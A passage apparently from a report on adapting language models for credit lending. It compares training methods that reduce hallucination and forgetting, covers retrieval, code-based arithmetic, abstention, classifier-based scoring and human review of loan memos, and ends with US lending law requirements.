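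Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured hallucination directly in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*. Their method, NOVA, has the model answer each training instruction several times. An example gets a high familiarity score if the answers agree with one another and with the answer in the training data. A second model rates each example's quality, and NOVA averages the familiarity and quality rankings.

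The researchers trained one copy of LLaMA-3-8B on all 52,002 examples in a public instruction set and another on the 5% that NOVA ranked highest. They had both models write biographies and checked each claim. The factual accuracy score was 42.4 with all the data and 50.3 with the selected 5%. Both sets of biographies contained about the same number of facts, so the score didn't rise just because the model wrote less. On questions with supplied documents, which are closer to work with loan files, the average faithfulness score rose from 39.9 to 44.8.

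Familiarity may not explain the whole gain. Models trained on 5% of the data, chosen by three other methods designed to find good examples instead of familiar ones, scored between 47.9 and 48.2 on the biographies. With 15%, the scores fell to between 42.2 and 44.3, close to the result for all the data. Training on fewer examples may therefore account for much of the improvement. The main results don't include a model trained on a random 5%, which would have shown how much.

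In another experiment, with a different set of answers to the same instructions, selecting data only for familiarity raised the factual score to 55.6, compared with 50.5 for the full method and 41.9 for training on all the data. But the score for following instructions fell to 48.6, compared with about 64 for the other two. A lender's model trained this way might invent fewer figures but also write memos that don't follow the bank's format.

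Filtering training data by what a model already knows works poorly for borrower records, because the model can't know whether a particular applicant will repay. If it answers "good" for every borrower, those who repaid will look "highly known" and those who defaulted will look "unknown". Removing the unknown records would then remove every default, leaving the model nothing to learn about risk. The filter makes more sense for training examples about accounting terms, laws and lending rules, which a model can know before fine-tuning.

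Dropping unfamiliar examples also discards a chance to teach abstention. Gekhman and colleagues tried keeping the unknown questions but changing their answers to "I don't know". In a training set that was half unknown, this changed the results after 50 passes as follows:

| Answers in the training data | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

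The model's share of correct answers fell by about four points, and it gave about two-thirds fewer wrong answers. A lender could apply the same idea by including incomplete loan files in its training data, with answers that name the missing document. It would also need enough complete files so that the model doesn't learn to abstain when the evidence is there.

### An experiment that would test ZiGong's claim

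Researchers could test whether TracSeq reduces hallucination and forgetting by fine-tuning copies of one model on different selections from the same credit data. The copies trained on half the data should all get the same number of training steps.

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| All the data against the original model | The effect of fine-tuning without selection |
| A random half against all the data | The effect of using less data |
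| Half chosen by TracInCP against a random half | The effect of choosing by influence |
| Half chosen by TracSeq against half chosen by TracInCP | The effect of the decay factor |
| ZiGong's 30/70 mixture against a random set of the same size | Whether 30% selected data is enough to matter |

The data should contain several years of monthly records for each borrower. Researchers would train on the earlier months, choose records using one group of borrowers in a later period, and test the models on a different group in a still later period. They should try decay by checkpoint and decay by record age. Training a model on a half chosen with RDS+, which doesn't use gradients, would show whether gradients improve selection enough to justify the extra computation.

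Each model would then write credit memos from complete and incomplete files, and reviewers who don't know which model wrote a memo would check its claims against the file. If 10% of claims are false without data selection and 8% with it, the test needs about 3,200 claims per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 160 memos of 20 claims each, or more if errors tend to occur in the same memos.

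To measure forgetting, the researchers would give every model the same questions on general knowledge, financial ratios and lending rules before and after fine-tuning, and count how many correct answers each model lost. They should also test the original model twice, as Li and colleagues did, to see how many answers change by chance. They would use KS and ROC-AUC to check whether any reduction in false statements came with worse predictions.

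The experiment should include a 2026 open model as well as Mistral 7B. A newer model may already state more of the lending rules correctly and make fewer errors with figures, which would leave less for data selection to improve.

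## Which training methods preserve earlier knowledge?

Several training methods reduce forgetting, but most also make the model learn less from the new data. Developers can mix general examples into the credit data, limit how much the weights change, average the tuned model with the original, or train the model on its own answers. Most tests of these methods have been in programming, mathematics, law and medicine. In the one test on a credit model, the model lost a lot of earlier knowledge, even though its developers had mixed in other data to prevent this.

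### Mixing general examples into the credit data

Replay means adding examples of earlier skills to the new training data. Training then counts errors on both kinds of example, so it is less likely to make changes that improve credit answers but worsen general ones.

Suppose a lender can train on at most 100,000 examples and 5% of its borrowers default. For this invented case, the last two columns of the table show how one training step affects each kind of error.

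| General share | Credit records | Defaults among them | General examples | Change in general error | Change in credit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 0 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 10% | 90,000 | 4,500 | 10,000 | +0.08 | −0.88 |
| 30% | 70,000 | 3,500 | 30,000 | −0.16 | −0.64 |

These changes are in multiples of the learning rate and follow from the earlier formula for a small step. Both gradients have length 1 and their dot product is −0.2, so the two kinds of data conflict slightly. If general data makes up a share r of the training data, general error changes by −[(1 − r) × (−0.2) + r × 1].

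With 10% replay, general examples replace a tenth of the credit records. This removes 500 defaults from the training data and reduces the step's damage to general skills by 60%. With 30% replay, the damage stops, but the training data loses 1,500 defaults and each step improves the credit answers by about a third less. Small groups suffer most. If 200 of the original defaulters were self-employed, only about 140 would remain at the 30% share. The lender could instead keep all its credit records and add general examples, which would take 11% more training for a 10% share and 43% more for a 30% share.

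Replay has little effect at first, because a model that already answers the general examples well has a small gradient on them. The gradient grows as the model starts to forget.

Li and colleagues tested replay on Llama-2-7B. Further training lowered the model's average score on general tests from 51.92 to 45.22 without replay, but only to 48.09 with it, which avoids about 43% of the loss. They also point out that developers often don't disclose what they trained a model on. In those cases, a lender can't replay the original examples and has to find a substitute.

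*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of substitute data matters. It fine-tuned seven models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on 60,000 examples, half general and half legal or medical, and the models still forgot. Removing the general half from the legal data made some skills worse and others better. Training on a broad public instruction set instead of the legal mixture didn't consistently reduce forgetting either.

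A lender should probably replay examples of the skills it wants the model to keep, such as calculating a debt-to-income ratio or naming a missing document. The randomly selected 70% of ZiGong's training set comes from the same credit data as the other 30%, so it is not this kind of replay.

### Limiting how far the weights move

Another approach adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

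total error = error on new examples + λ × Σ sᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ,original)²

Here wᵢ is a weight, sᵢ is its importance for earlier skills, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 10 and sᵢ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the error, and moving it by 0.2 adds 0.4. Training will make the larger move only if it lowers the error on credit examples by more than 0.4. The simplest version, called an L2 penalty, sets every sᵢ to 1.

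LoRA restricts the kind of change training can make to the weights, but not its size. Its rank, the inner width of the matrices it adds, determines how many numbers it trains. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers (0.8% of the full matrix), rank 64 trains 524,288 (3.1%) and rank 256 trains about 2.1 million (12.5%).

The best-known comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, then measured its earlier skills with three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming instructions, the model solved 35.8% of test problems with LoRA at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64, compared with 49.7% after full fine-tuning. But the rank 64 model scored 50.9 on the earlier skills, compared with 41.4 for the fully fine-tuned one. At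 rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on programming and still forgot less.

In mathematics, LoRA had no such advantage. At rank 256, it forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, scoring 56.7 against 55.9 on the earlier skills after 16 passes through the data. Biderman and colleagues concluded that full fine-tuning could offer the better trade-off there. In the same study, weight decay, a common penalty that pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their original values, did not reduce forgetting. LoRA mainly saves memory, and with standard software it tends to train more slowly than full fine-tuning.

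*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fit the new task equally well and found that LoRA still forgot less, so learning less does not fully explain why LoRA forgets less. But in a test on RoBERTa, a small older model, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning when the learning rate was high. This is a practical danger because Biderman and colleagues recommend the highest learning rate at which training stays stable. A lender that follows this advice should check both forgetting and progress on the credit task at each rate it tries.

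Developers can also combine LoRA with a penalty for changing weights, scaled by each weight's importance to earlier skills. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA still caused a substantial loss of earlier skills, and the penalty avoided roughly 4 percentage points of that loss. Stronger penalties preserved more but made the model learn less or learn more slowly. Estimating each weight's importance requires a sample of general data, and broader samples worked better, so developers still have to decide which skills to protect.

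Thede and colleagues found the same trade-off in newer models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, where higher ranks improved legal performance but increased forgetting.

### Averaging the original and tuned models

After fine-tuning, a developer can average the two sets of weights:

w = α × w_original + (1 − α) × w_tuned

The parameter α is the original model's share of the averaged weights, from 0 (only the tuned model) to 1 (only the original). With LoRA, averaging multiplies the added matrix BA by 1 − α. Averaging needs no general training data and almost no computing, so a lender can test ten values of α in an afternoon.

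Averaging did better than replay in Li and colleagues' experiment, with a general score of 51.04, less than a point below the original model's. But the comparison includes only general scores, and averaging may preserve old knowledge partly by undoing the new training. Their own method, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the error, scored 52.23. Each of its training steps takes about twice as much computation, so they used it for one pass through the data and the ordinary method for two. Some of the benefit may therefore come from less training.

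Averaging has worked less well in other tests. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) averaged three tuned 7-billion-parameter models with their starting points. For two of them, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3, adding even a little of the original model lowered performance, severely for OpenThinker3. A network's output doesn't change linearly with its weights, so averaging two good models can produce one that is worse than either. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights in their models had moved too far apart for averaging to work.

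This suggests that averaging is more promising after a short fine-tuning run than after a long one. Thede and colleagues tested a more elaborate form of merging on legal models and found that the trade-off remained. Versions with more of the tuned model had more legal knowledge but had lost more earlier knowledge.

### Training on the model's own answers

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce answers that a person or another model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

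In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, using mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on earlier skills almost unchanged, while imitation lowered them, most sharply in mathematics.

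Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct answers, and reinforcement learning favours those the model was already likely to give. They measure the distance between the original and tuned models with KL divergence:

KL = Σ p_new(y) × log(p_new(y) / p_original(y))

The sum runs over the possible answers y. Suppose a model has to calculate a debt-to-income ratio, and both "40%" and "0.4" count as correct.

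| Answer | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After imitating examples that all use "0.4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40%" | 30% | 75% | 0% |
| "0.4" | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| KL from the original | 0 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

Both tuned models now always answer correctly. Reinforcement learning only removed the wrong answers and kept the 3 to 1 ratio between the correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among all ways of always being right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Imitation also made the model abandon its preferred format, and that change may spread to questions unrelated to the new task.

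In a small image-recognition experiment, KL on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting when averaged over the original model's answers, and 93% when calculated as described above. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%, which may help explain why weight penalties work imperfectly. In the language models, KL accounted for 71%. Nobody knows exactly why a larger shift on a new task damages old skills, or whether the same relationship holds in the largest models.

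The answers a model is trained on affect forgetting more than the training algorithm does. In the image experiment, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the original model's behaviour.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on KL, but removing it made little difference in most of their tests. Training the model to imitate answers it had written before training was not enough to prevent forgetting. Having it write new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, and this takes less computation than generating them at every step. Lowering the learning rate in ordinary imitation also reduced forgetting, but the model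 never did as well on the new task, even with more passes.

Harmon and colleagues' results fit this less well. They examined nearly 30 combinations of models and training methods and saw similar forgetting after imitation and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Most of these were published models that also differed in their data and starting points, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. The controlled experiments are better evidence that training on the model's own answers helps, but they used small models and short training runs. In real training programmes, other differences may matter more, such as the breadth of the data. Models trained on a narrow set of programming problems forgot a lot, while models trained on a broader mixture forgot less.

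Two papers from January 2026 describe ways to preserve earlier knowledge without a conventional reward. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the output of a model with an expert's example in its prompt to teach the same model without the example. They report higher accuracy on new tasks and much less forgetting than with imitation. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a related method on programming. The model learned more and forgot less when it learned from its own attempts than when it directly imitated the teacher's answers.

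Reinforcement learning suits credit tasks with a checkable answer, such as finding an income on a payslip or calculating a ratio, but it is a poor way to train a credit score. If a model earns a point for each correct "good" or "bad", it earns the most points by answering "good" for every borrower whose risk is below 50%. It would then give that answer with near certainty for both a borrower with a 3% risk and one with a 30% risk, so the lender couldn't rank them by risk. Training the model to imitate past outcomes avoids this problem because it pushes the model's probabilities towards the actual default rates.

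### What did financial models keep?

In *Balancing Speciality and Versatility* (2024), Zhang, Wu and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons of these methods on financial data. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Chinese version of Llama to answer financial questions. The general score is the average across tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The last two columns compare each method's gain and loss with those of full fine-tuning.

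| Method | Finance score | General score | Share of finance gain | Share of general loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.377 | 0.520 | | |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.476 | 0.401 | 100% | 100% |
| L2 penalty | 0.437 | 0.440 | 61% | 67% |
| LoRA | 0.418 | 0.480 | 42% | 33% |
| Averaging | 0.431 | 0.485 | 54% | 29% |
| CoFiTune | 0.435 | 0.495 | 59% | 21% |

The L2 penalty reduced the gain in finance score by about as much as it reduced the loss of general skills. LoRA did a little better, and averaging did better than LoRA. CoFiTune, the researchers' own method, had the smallest loss. It trains only some of the weights in the second quarter of the model's layers and makes smaller changes to those that seem important for general skills. The finance score measures how closely an answer's wording and meaning match a reference answer, so a fluent answer with a wrong figure could score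 well. The comparison did not include replay.

Yan and Zhu (2025) ran the most relevant test for lenders in *CreditLLM*. They turned descriptions of 238 loan products from nine Chinese banks into about 53,000 questions and answers, then used these to fine-tune existing financial models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. At least 20% of each training batch was older financial data, and at least 10% was general data. The table shows how one of these models, CFGPT, did on the financial tests its original developers used.

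| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising company names | 0.765 | 0.417 |
| Recognising product names | 0.295 | 0.216 |
| Classifying report sections | 0.464 | 0.415 |
| Classifying events | 0.702 | 0.668 |
| Classifying sentiment | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| Summarising | 0.572 | 0.306 |
| Describing risks | 0.594 | 0.378 |
| Making suggestions | 0.589 | 0.294 |

The average of the eight scores fell from 0.593 to 0.417. The gain on the new credit tasks was small by comparison, with the average over ten tasks rising from 0.396 to 0.416 for the version of CFGPT named in this test. A different version gained more, from 0.446 to 0.535. Yan and Zhu call the losses acceptable on most tasks, but a lender that needs summaries of company accounts would probably disagree.

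Replay seems to have done little here. Adding the older financial data to training raised the average score on the eight tests only from 0.405 to 0.414. One possible reason is that Yan and Zhu had just 3,000 older financial examples and repeated them to fill the batches. They did not test general knowledge, so the effect of the 10% general data is unknown.

Other developers mix general and financial data from the beginning. XuanYuan 2.0, a Chinese financial chat model from 2023, was trained on a single shuffled dataset of general and financial text and instructions, rather than on financial text first and instructions afterwards. Its developers call this hybrid tuning. Zhang and Yang (2025), in *FinMoE*, used the same method for a newer model with 7 billion parameters, which also combines the outputs of several parallel sub-networks using weights that depend on the input.

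FinMoE scored 80.0 on finance, compared with 52.4 for Qwen-7B, a general model of similar size. Across the five other categories, FinMoE averaged 59.0 and Qwen-7B averaged 58.5. FinMoE was better at academic subjects (68.5 against 56.7) and worse at programming (20.7 against 30.2). These results show that a small financial model can have broad general skills, but not that hybrid tuning prevents forgetting, because Zhang and Yang give no scores from before the tuning and no results for the same model trained in two stages.

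None of these three financial studies counted false statements. Thede and colleagues did so for their legal and medical models, and scores for avoiding hallucination fell by only about 1% to 5%. Hallucination was a much larger problem in Li and Liu's experiment, where fine-tuning on a small synthetic dataset led Mistral-7B to invent amounts in most of its summaries. The legal and medical training data was larger and more varied, which may explain the difference, but no one has tested this directly.

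Other losses in the legal models could matter to a lender too. All three model families became 4.6% to 8.2% worse at citing the right source. Llama's performance in languages other than English fell by up to 29.4%. After imitation training, Gemma models also became 54.9% less likely to attempt tasks with missing information. Thede and colleagues count this as forgetting, but a lender may prefer a model that doesn't attempt an assessment when information such as a payslip is missing.

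Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, caused much less forgetting than imitation in these experiments. In a test with matched training data, the average loss was 2.7%, compared with 12.7% for imitation. Preference training after imitation also restored some of the lost skills. A lender could build such pairs from bankers' corrections, with the model's draft as the worse answer and the corrected memo as the better one.

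### Leaving the model unchanged

A lender can avoid making the model forget by not fine-tuning it. Instead, the lender puts instructions, a few examples and the relevant documents in the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. The lender pays for longer prompts, and the model may follow the lender's format less reliably than a tuned one would.

The unchanged language model would usually predict default less accurately than a tuned one. But in the Chilean study, LightGBM ranked borrowers at least as well as the tuned models did, so the lender could use LightGBM for scoring and the unchanged language model for reading and writing.

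LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, so a lender can store the added matrices separately and load them only for the task they were trained on. A request to classify a loan would go to the tuned model, and a question about a debt-to-income ratio would go to the original, which retains its earlier knowledge. The lender needs a reliable way to send each request to the right version, and still has to test whether the tuned model has kept the skills its task requires.

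## What reduces false outputs without retraining?

A lender can reduce false outputs without changing the language model by controlling what the model receives, giving some of the work to ordinary software, and checking the result. Retrieval and code-based calculation have the best evidence, although the tests used company reports, not loan files.

Suppose a self-employed electrician applies for a loan. Her 2025 tax return shows turnover of €72,000 and profit of €48,000, and the file also holds bank statements and a list of debts. With the new loan, her debt payments would total €1,400 a month. The bank refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 30% of income. It also requires a 2024 tax return, which she forgot to upload.

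### Finding the right passage

Retrieval means searching the documents for relevant passages and putting them in the model's prompt. Software splits the file into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It turns the question into a list too, then picks the passages whose lists are most similar. The lender can tell the model to answer only from these passages and to cite one for each claim. If the memo cites page 3 of the tax return for the electrician's income, a banker can check it in seconds.

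Sporer's test on annual reports used a simple system of this kind, which gave each model the five passages most similar to the question. For 575 of the 2,967 questions, those passages lacked some of the information needed. The 20 models answered 77.9% of questions correctly when the passages were sufficient and 12.0% when they were not, which works out at about 65% overall. Even with perfect retrieval, more than one answer in five would probably still be wrong. Failed searches accounted for 48.9% of all failures and misreading for 44.7%.

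*Fin-RATE* (2026), a test on SEC filings, distinguishes three ways a search can fail. The search may miss the key passage, rank it too low, or surround it with misleading ones. For example, a search for the electrician's annual income might return five bank statements full of customer payments and miss the tax return.

Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, trained the search tool rather than the language model on passages that are easy to confuse, such as those on the same measure in different years, or on revenue and cost of revenue. This raised the share of needed passages among the top five results from 72.6% to 82.3%.

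A model can also misread the right passage. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) reports that many failures happened after a system had found partly relevant evidence. Some models read the wrong row of the right table, and others found the right company but the wrong period. In the electrician's case, the model might cite the correct page but report her turnover of €72,000 as her income. Her debt payments would then appear to take 23% of her income instead of 35%, and the bank would approve a loan that its rules forbid. Software that only checks whether €72,000 appears on the cited page would not catch this error.

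Sporer counted a figure with the wrong label or year as an error but not as a hallucination, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate of 0.08% may leave out many false figures. The model gave wrong or incomplete answers to 23.4% of the questions whose passages contained enough information to answer them. Models had particular trouble with unfamiliar formats. Only two of the 20 correctly gave the 2023 revenue growth of Bajaj Finance, an Indian lender, and six, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, made up a figure.

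### Leaving the arithmetic to code

Once the model has found the electrician's profit, it can write a short program to calculate the ratio. The program divides €48,000 by 12 to get a monthly income of €4,000, then divides €1,400 by that to get 35%. Ordinary software runs the program, so the model doesn't have to do the division itself.

Shu and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V3 on 1,147 FinQA questions. Their full system, which also repeats searches and checks its own answers, got 76.8% right, compared with 53.3% for the model without retrieval or code. Arithmetic errors fell 88%, from 208 to 25.

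They attribute this drop to the code, but the two systems differed in several other ways. When they replaced only the code with calculations written out in words, accuracy fell by 3.7 points, or about 42 questions. In another experiment, using code beat answering immediately by 13.3 points but beat writing out the steps by only 5.8. Much of the improvement may therefore come from working in steps.

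Code also can't ensure that the model picks the right formula. In one of the paper's examples, a company's operating expenses rose from $2,847 million to $3,214 million over two years, a compound rate of 6.25% a year. Without code, the model halved the total growth and got 6.45%. A program with the same formula would have produced the same wrong answer. A lender can avoid this by writing the formulas for its standard ratios itself and using the model only to supply the inputs.

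Those inputs were the main remaining problem. Of the full system's 266 errors, 79 came from extracting the wrong data and 77 from questions that needed several tables. The simpler system made 76 errors on multi-table questions, so the added components did not reduce these errors.

### Stopping when a document is missing

The bank wants the electrician's average profit over two years, but the file covers only one. Ordinary software can enforce this requirement if the language model first turns the file into a form with named fields, such as "profit 2025" and "profit 2024". If a required field is empty, the software stops the application and requests the missing document.

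In the first step that *GenAI on Wall Street* (Shen, 2025) describes for investment banks, a language model can turn two traders' requests for the same product into the same structured record, even if the requests are worded quite differently.

The rule works only if the model leaves the field empty. Pesaranghader and Li, researchers at the Canadian bank CIBC, illustrate the risk with a model that invents the effective date of a loan agreement. They suggest training models to answer "Not Stated" when a field is missing, but a lender can also put this instruction in the prompt.

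They also suggest restricting the model's output to an approved list, such as the credit ratings AAA, AA+ and AA. This prevents the model from inventing a rating that doesn't exist. But without a "Not Stated" option, the model would have to choose a rating even for a company that has none.

A stricter rule would also check the source of each value. The software would accept a 2024 profit only if the model cited a page from a 2024 tax return. If the model copied the 2025 figure into both fields, the software would reject the 2024 entry. Neither paper measured how many false outputs a missing-field rule prevents, but the check takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

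### How well do models abstain?

A missing-field rule covers only the fields the lender listed in advance. If a banker asks whether a €5,000 deposit in the electrician's account was a gift or a loan, and nothing in the file answers the question, the lender depends on the model to abstain.

A lender needs to measure two kinds of mistake, which Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *K-FinHallu*. A false acceptance is answering without enough evidence, and a false refusal is failing to answer when there is enough.

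The best models seem to hallucinate rarely when a search fails to retrieve sufficient passages. Sporer gives hallucination rates with and without these failed searches, and the difference implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated on only about three of the 575 affected questions, and Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, on about one. Both may still have given figures from the wrong year, which the grading treats differently from hallucinations.

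Sporer doesn't report how many answerable questions each model declined, but the models' accuracy sets an upper limit. Given sufficient passages, Gemini declined at most 23.4% of the questions and Kimi at most 16.5%.

Some refusals were unrelated to the evidence. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five financial questions about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. Chinese models gave such refusals in only 18 of 23,736 attempts, but a bank that lends to Chinese companies might see more of them.

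Earlier experiments give a clearer idea of how many correct answers are lost when a model abstains, though they used factual questions without documents. Gemini 3 Pro lost about one in seven of its correct answers under Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of asking twice, and Gekhman and colleagues' model lost about one in nine after training on "I don't know".

A lender could instead use a second model to block unsupported answers. Cho and colleagues tested this on 808 Korean financial conversations, half of them with a planted error. Llama-3.1-8B caught 95.8% of the errors but, judging by its scores, also flagged about 88% of the sound replies. Qwen3-8B flagged about 9% of the sound replies but caught just 53.3% of the errors. All the models, including leading ones, did worst at judging whether a refusal was justified.

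Prompts meant to reduce hallucination need the same kind of test. In *Large Language Model-Guided Credit Scoring*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) say that a two-step prompt reduces hallucination in their DeepSeek-based credit model. The abstract describes tests of credit scoring on three public datasets and one simulated dataset, but gives no count of false statements. The researchers also removed the model's written reasoning to make it more efficient, so a reviewer has less to check.

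### Letting a classifier do the scoring

The bank also needs a credit score for the electrician. It can calculate one with a conventional classifier, such as LightGBM, and use the language model only to read the documents beforehand and write the letter afterwards. The language model then doesn't have to guess the risk or the reasons for the decision. But a reading error can still affect the score. If the model enters €72,000 as her income, the classifier will score her as richer than she is.

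In their test of Claude Sonnet 5 on credit card customers, Datta and Prahallad also combined the model more closely with classifiers, using the classifiers to help write the prompt. F1 and recall in the table treat default as the positive class.

| Method | F1 | ROC-AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with 12 labeled examples | 0.498 | 0.719 | 47.3% |
| Claude told to imitate a random forest | 0.502 | 0.724 | 48.0% |
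| Claude given only the forest's eight most important features | 0.529 | 0.723 | 54.3% |
| The same, plus the forest's prediction | 0.524 | 0.782 | 49.1% |
| The same, plus predictions from three classifiers | 0.510 | 0.776 | 44.6% |
| Random forest alone | 0.479 | 0.790 | 37.3% |

Telling Claude to act as a random forest and listing the forest's main features made no significant difference. Removing the 15 less important features helped Claude catch more defaulters. Compared with choosing example customers at random, using the forest to choose them lowered F1 by 0.057 for borderline examples and 0.029 for typical ones.

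Adding the forest's prediction improved Claude's ranking, but the gain in F1 over the basic prompt was within the margin of error. Adding two more classifiers brought no further improvement, probably because all three made similar predictions. Claude's output did not improve the forest's results either.

Even the best combination ranked customers slightly worse than the forest did by itself. The study used one dataset and one set of examples for each method, and it didn't count false statements. A lender that wants fewer false statements has little reason to pass a finished score through a language model, which might change the score.

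### Matching remedies to causes

Pesaranghader and Li propose choosing a remedy for a hallucination based on its likely cause. Their framework divides causes into three groups, which the table applies to the electrician's file.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It gives a wrong income with high confidence | Adjust its confidence, or compare several answers |
| The context | The prompt asks for "income" without defining it | Write a clearer prompt, or shorten the documents |
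| The training data | It applies last year's lending limit | Retrieve the current rules, or fine-tune on verified examples |

After each correction, the system repeats the check that found the problem. If the problem remains, it tries another group of remedies or sends the case to a person. This could save a lender from expensive mistakes, such as retraining a model when the prompt should have asked for "profit on the 2025 tax return".

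One way to adjust confidence is temperature scaling. A model calculates a raw score z for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, T, before the conversion:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together but keeps their order, so the likeliest answer stays the same. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with 95% confidence but is right only 75% of the time. Setting T to about 2.7 lowers its confidence to 75%. A lender that sends every answer below 90% confidence to a banker would then have these answers reviewed, although the model's answers would be no better.

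Pesaranghader and Li describe how the framework would extract data from loan applications and contracts, and say its benefits include fewer hallucinations. They report no dataset, error rate or comparison with a simpler system, so the paper does not test the framework or any of its parts.

Shu and colleagues tested a similar loop of checking and correcting. Their system checked whether it had enough evidence, repeated the arithmetic and looked for contradictions between passages. In one case it detected that two tax figures came from different parts of a report, searched again and found the right one. The check caught 58.4% of wrong answers, but about a quarter of the answers it rejected were right. Removing the check lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, partly because a second search often failed to fix the error.

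### Do human reviewers catch the rest?

A banker reviews the electrician's memo at the end of the process. Banks also leave the final decision to people when they estimate losses on existing loans. In *Banks are using AI to review loans*, Lugo (2026) cites accounting advisers who say that AI does routine work on the files while people decide how much money to set aside. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having a person in charge doesn't make oversight reliable. Long use of automated systems can weaken the skills a reviewer needs.

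Human review of AI outputs can fail. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised experiment from November 2026 in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI system. As the researchers lowered the system's reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

At the start, the system was right 90% of the time, and the physicians would have done better by accepting all its answers, so they must have rejected some correct ones. At the end, when the system was always wrong, they still got about 42% of the cases wrong. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the system had become worse, and only 18 said so when asked.

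Having reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer might not solve this problem for banks. In the experiment, it did not improve physicians' performance. In the final stage, those who formed their own view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The experiment tested one medical skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the system failed much more abruptly than most real ones do, so a bank can't use the results to estimate how many errors its credit officers miss. Checking income against a tax return is also easier than judging a heart sound. Still, careful readers of financial documents make mistakes too. The people who answered Sporer's questions by hand were under no time pressure and were told to double-check everything, yet their accuracy was 82.8%, and about 2.8% of their output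 had no support in the source.

In a 2026 survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells software and information to banks, 34% of 230 US bank professionals chose reviewers' tendency to defer to AI as the greatest human risk to AI safety, according to American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*. Another 27% chose badly aligned incentives, such as rewarding staff for speed. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, told the newspaper that AI output had become so good that he could see how verification might not happen as it should. In American Banker's *Experts warn banks about the dangers of overreliance on AI*, the head of a lending technology company recalled executives justifying a plan with "the LLM said I should do this". These opinions don't show how often reviewers miss errors.

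Thorough checking can also cancel out the time that automation saves. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker a hypothetical example in which an AI agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them.

A bank can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some in the drafts, as the consultant Leigh Coney recommends. If it plants 50 false figures and the reviewers find 40, they have caught 80%. If they also find 24 real errors in the same drafts, the drafts probably contained about 30, and the reviewers missed about six. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. An invented bankruptcy would be too easy to spot, so the bank should also plant subtler errors, such as turnover reported as income with the correct page cited.

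## What do law and bank supervisors require?

A US lender that turns someone down must give specific and accurate reasons, so a hallucinated reason can break the law. US bank supervisors' guidance on testing models is not binding, and its main text leaves out generative AI, including language models that write text. The European Union's AI Act sets broader duties for systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Neither the US nor the EU rules specifically require a lender to measure hallucination or forgetting.

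### Specific and accurate reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids US lenders to discriminate based on traits such as race, sex or religion, and it entitles refused applicants to an explanation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes Regulation B, which implements the act. Once a consumer's application is complete, the lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must state its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them.

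Regulation B requires these reasons to be specific and to be the main ones. A letter can't just say that the applicant missed the minimum score or didn't meet the lender's internal policy.

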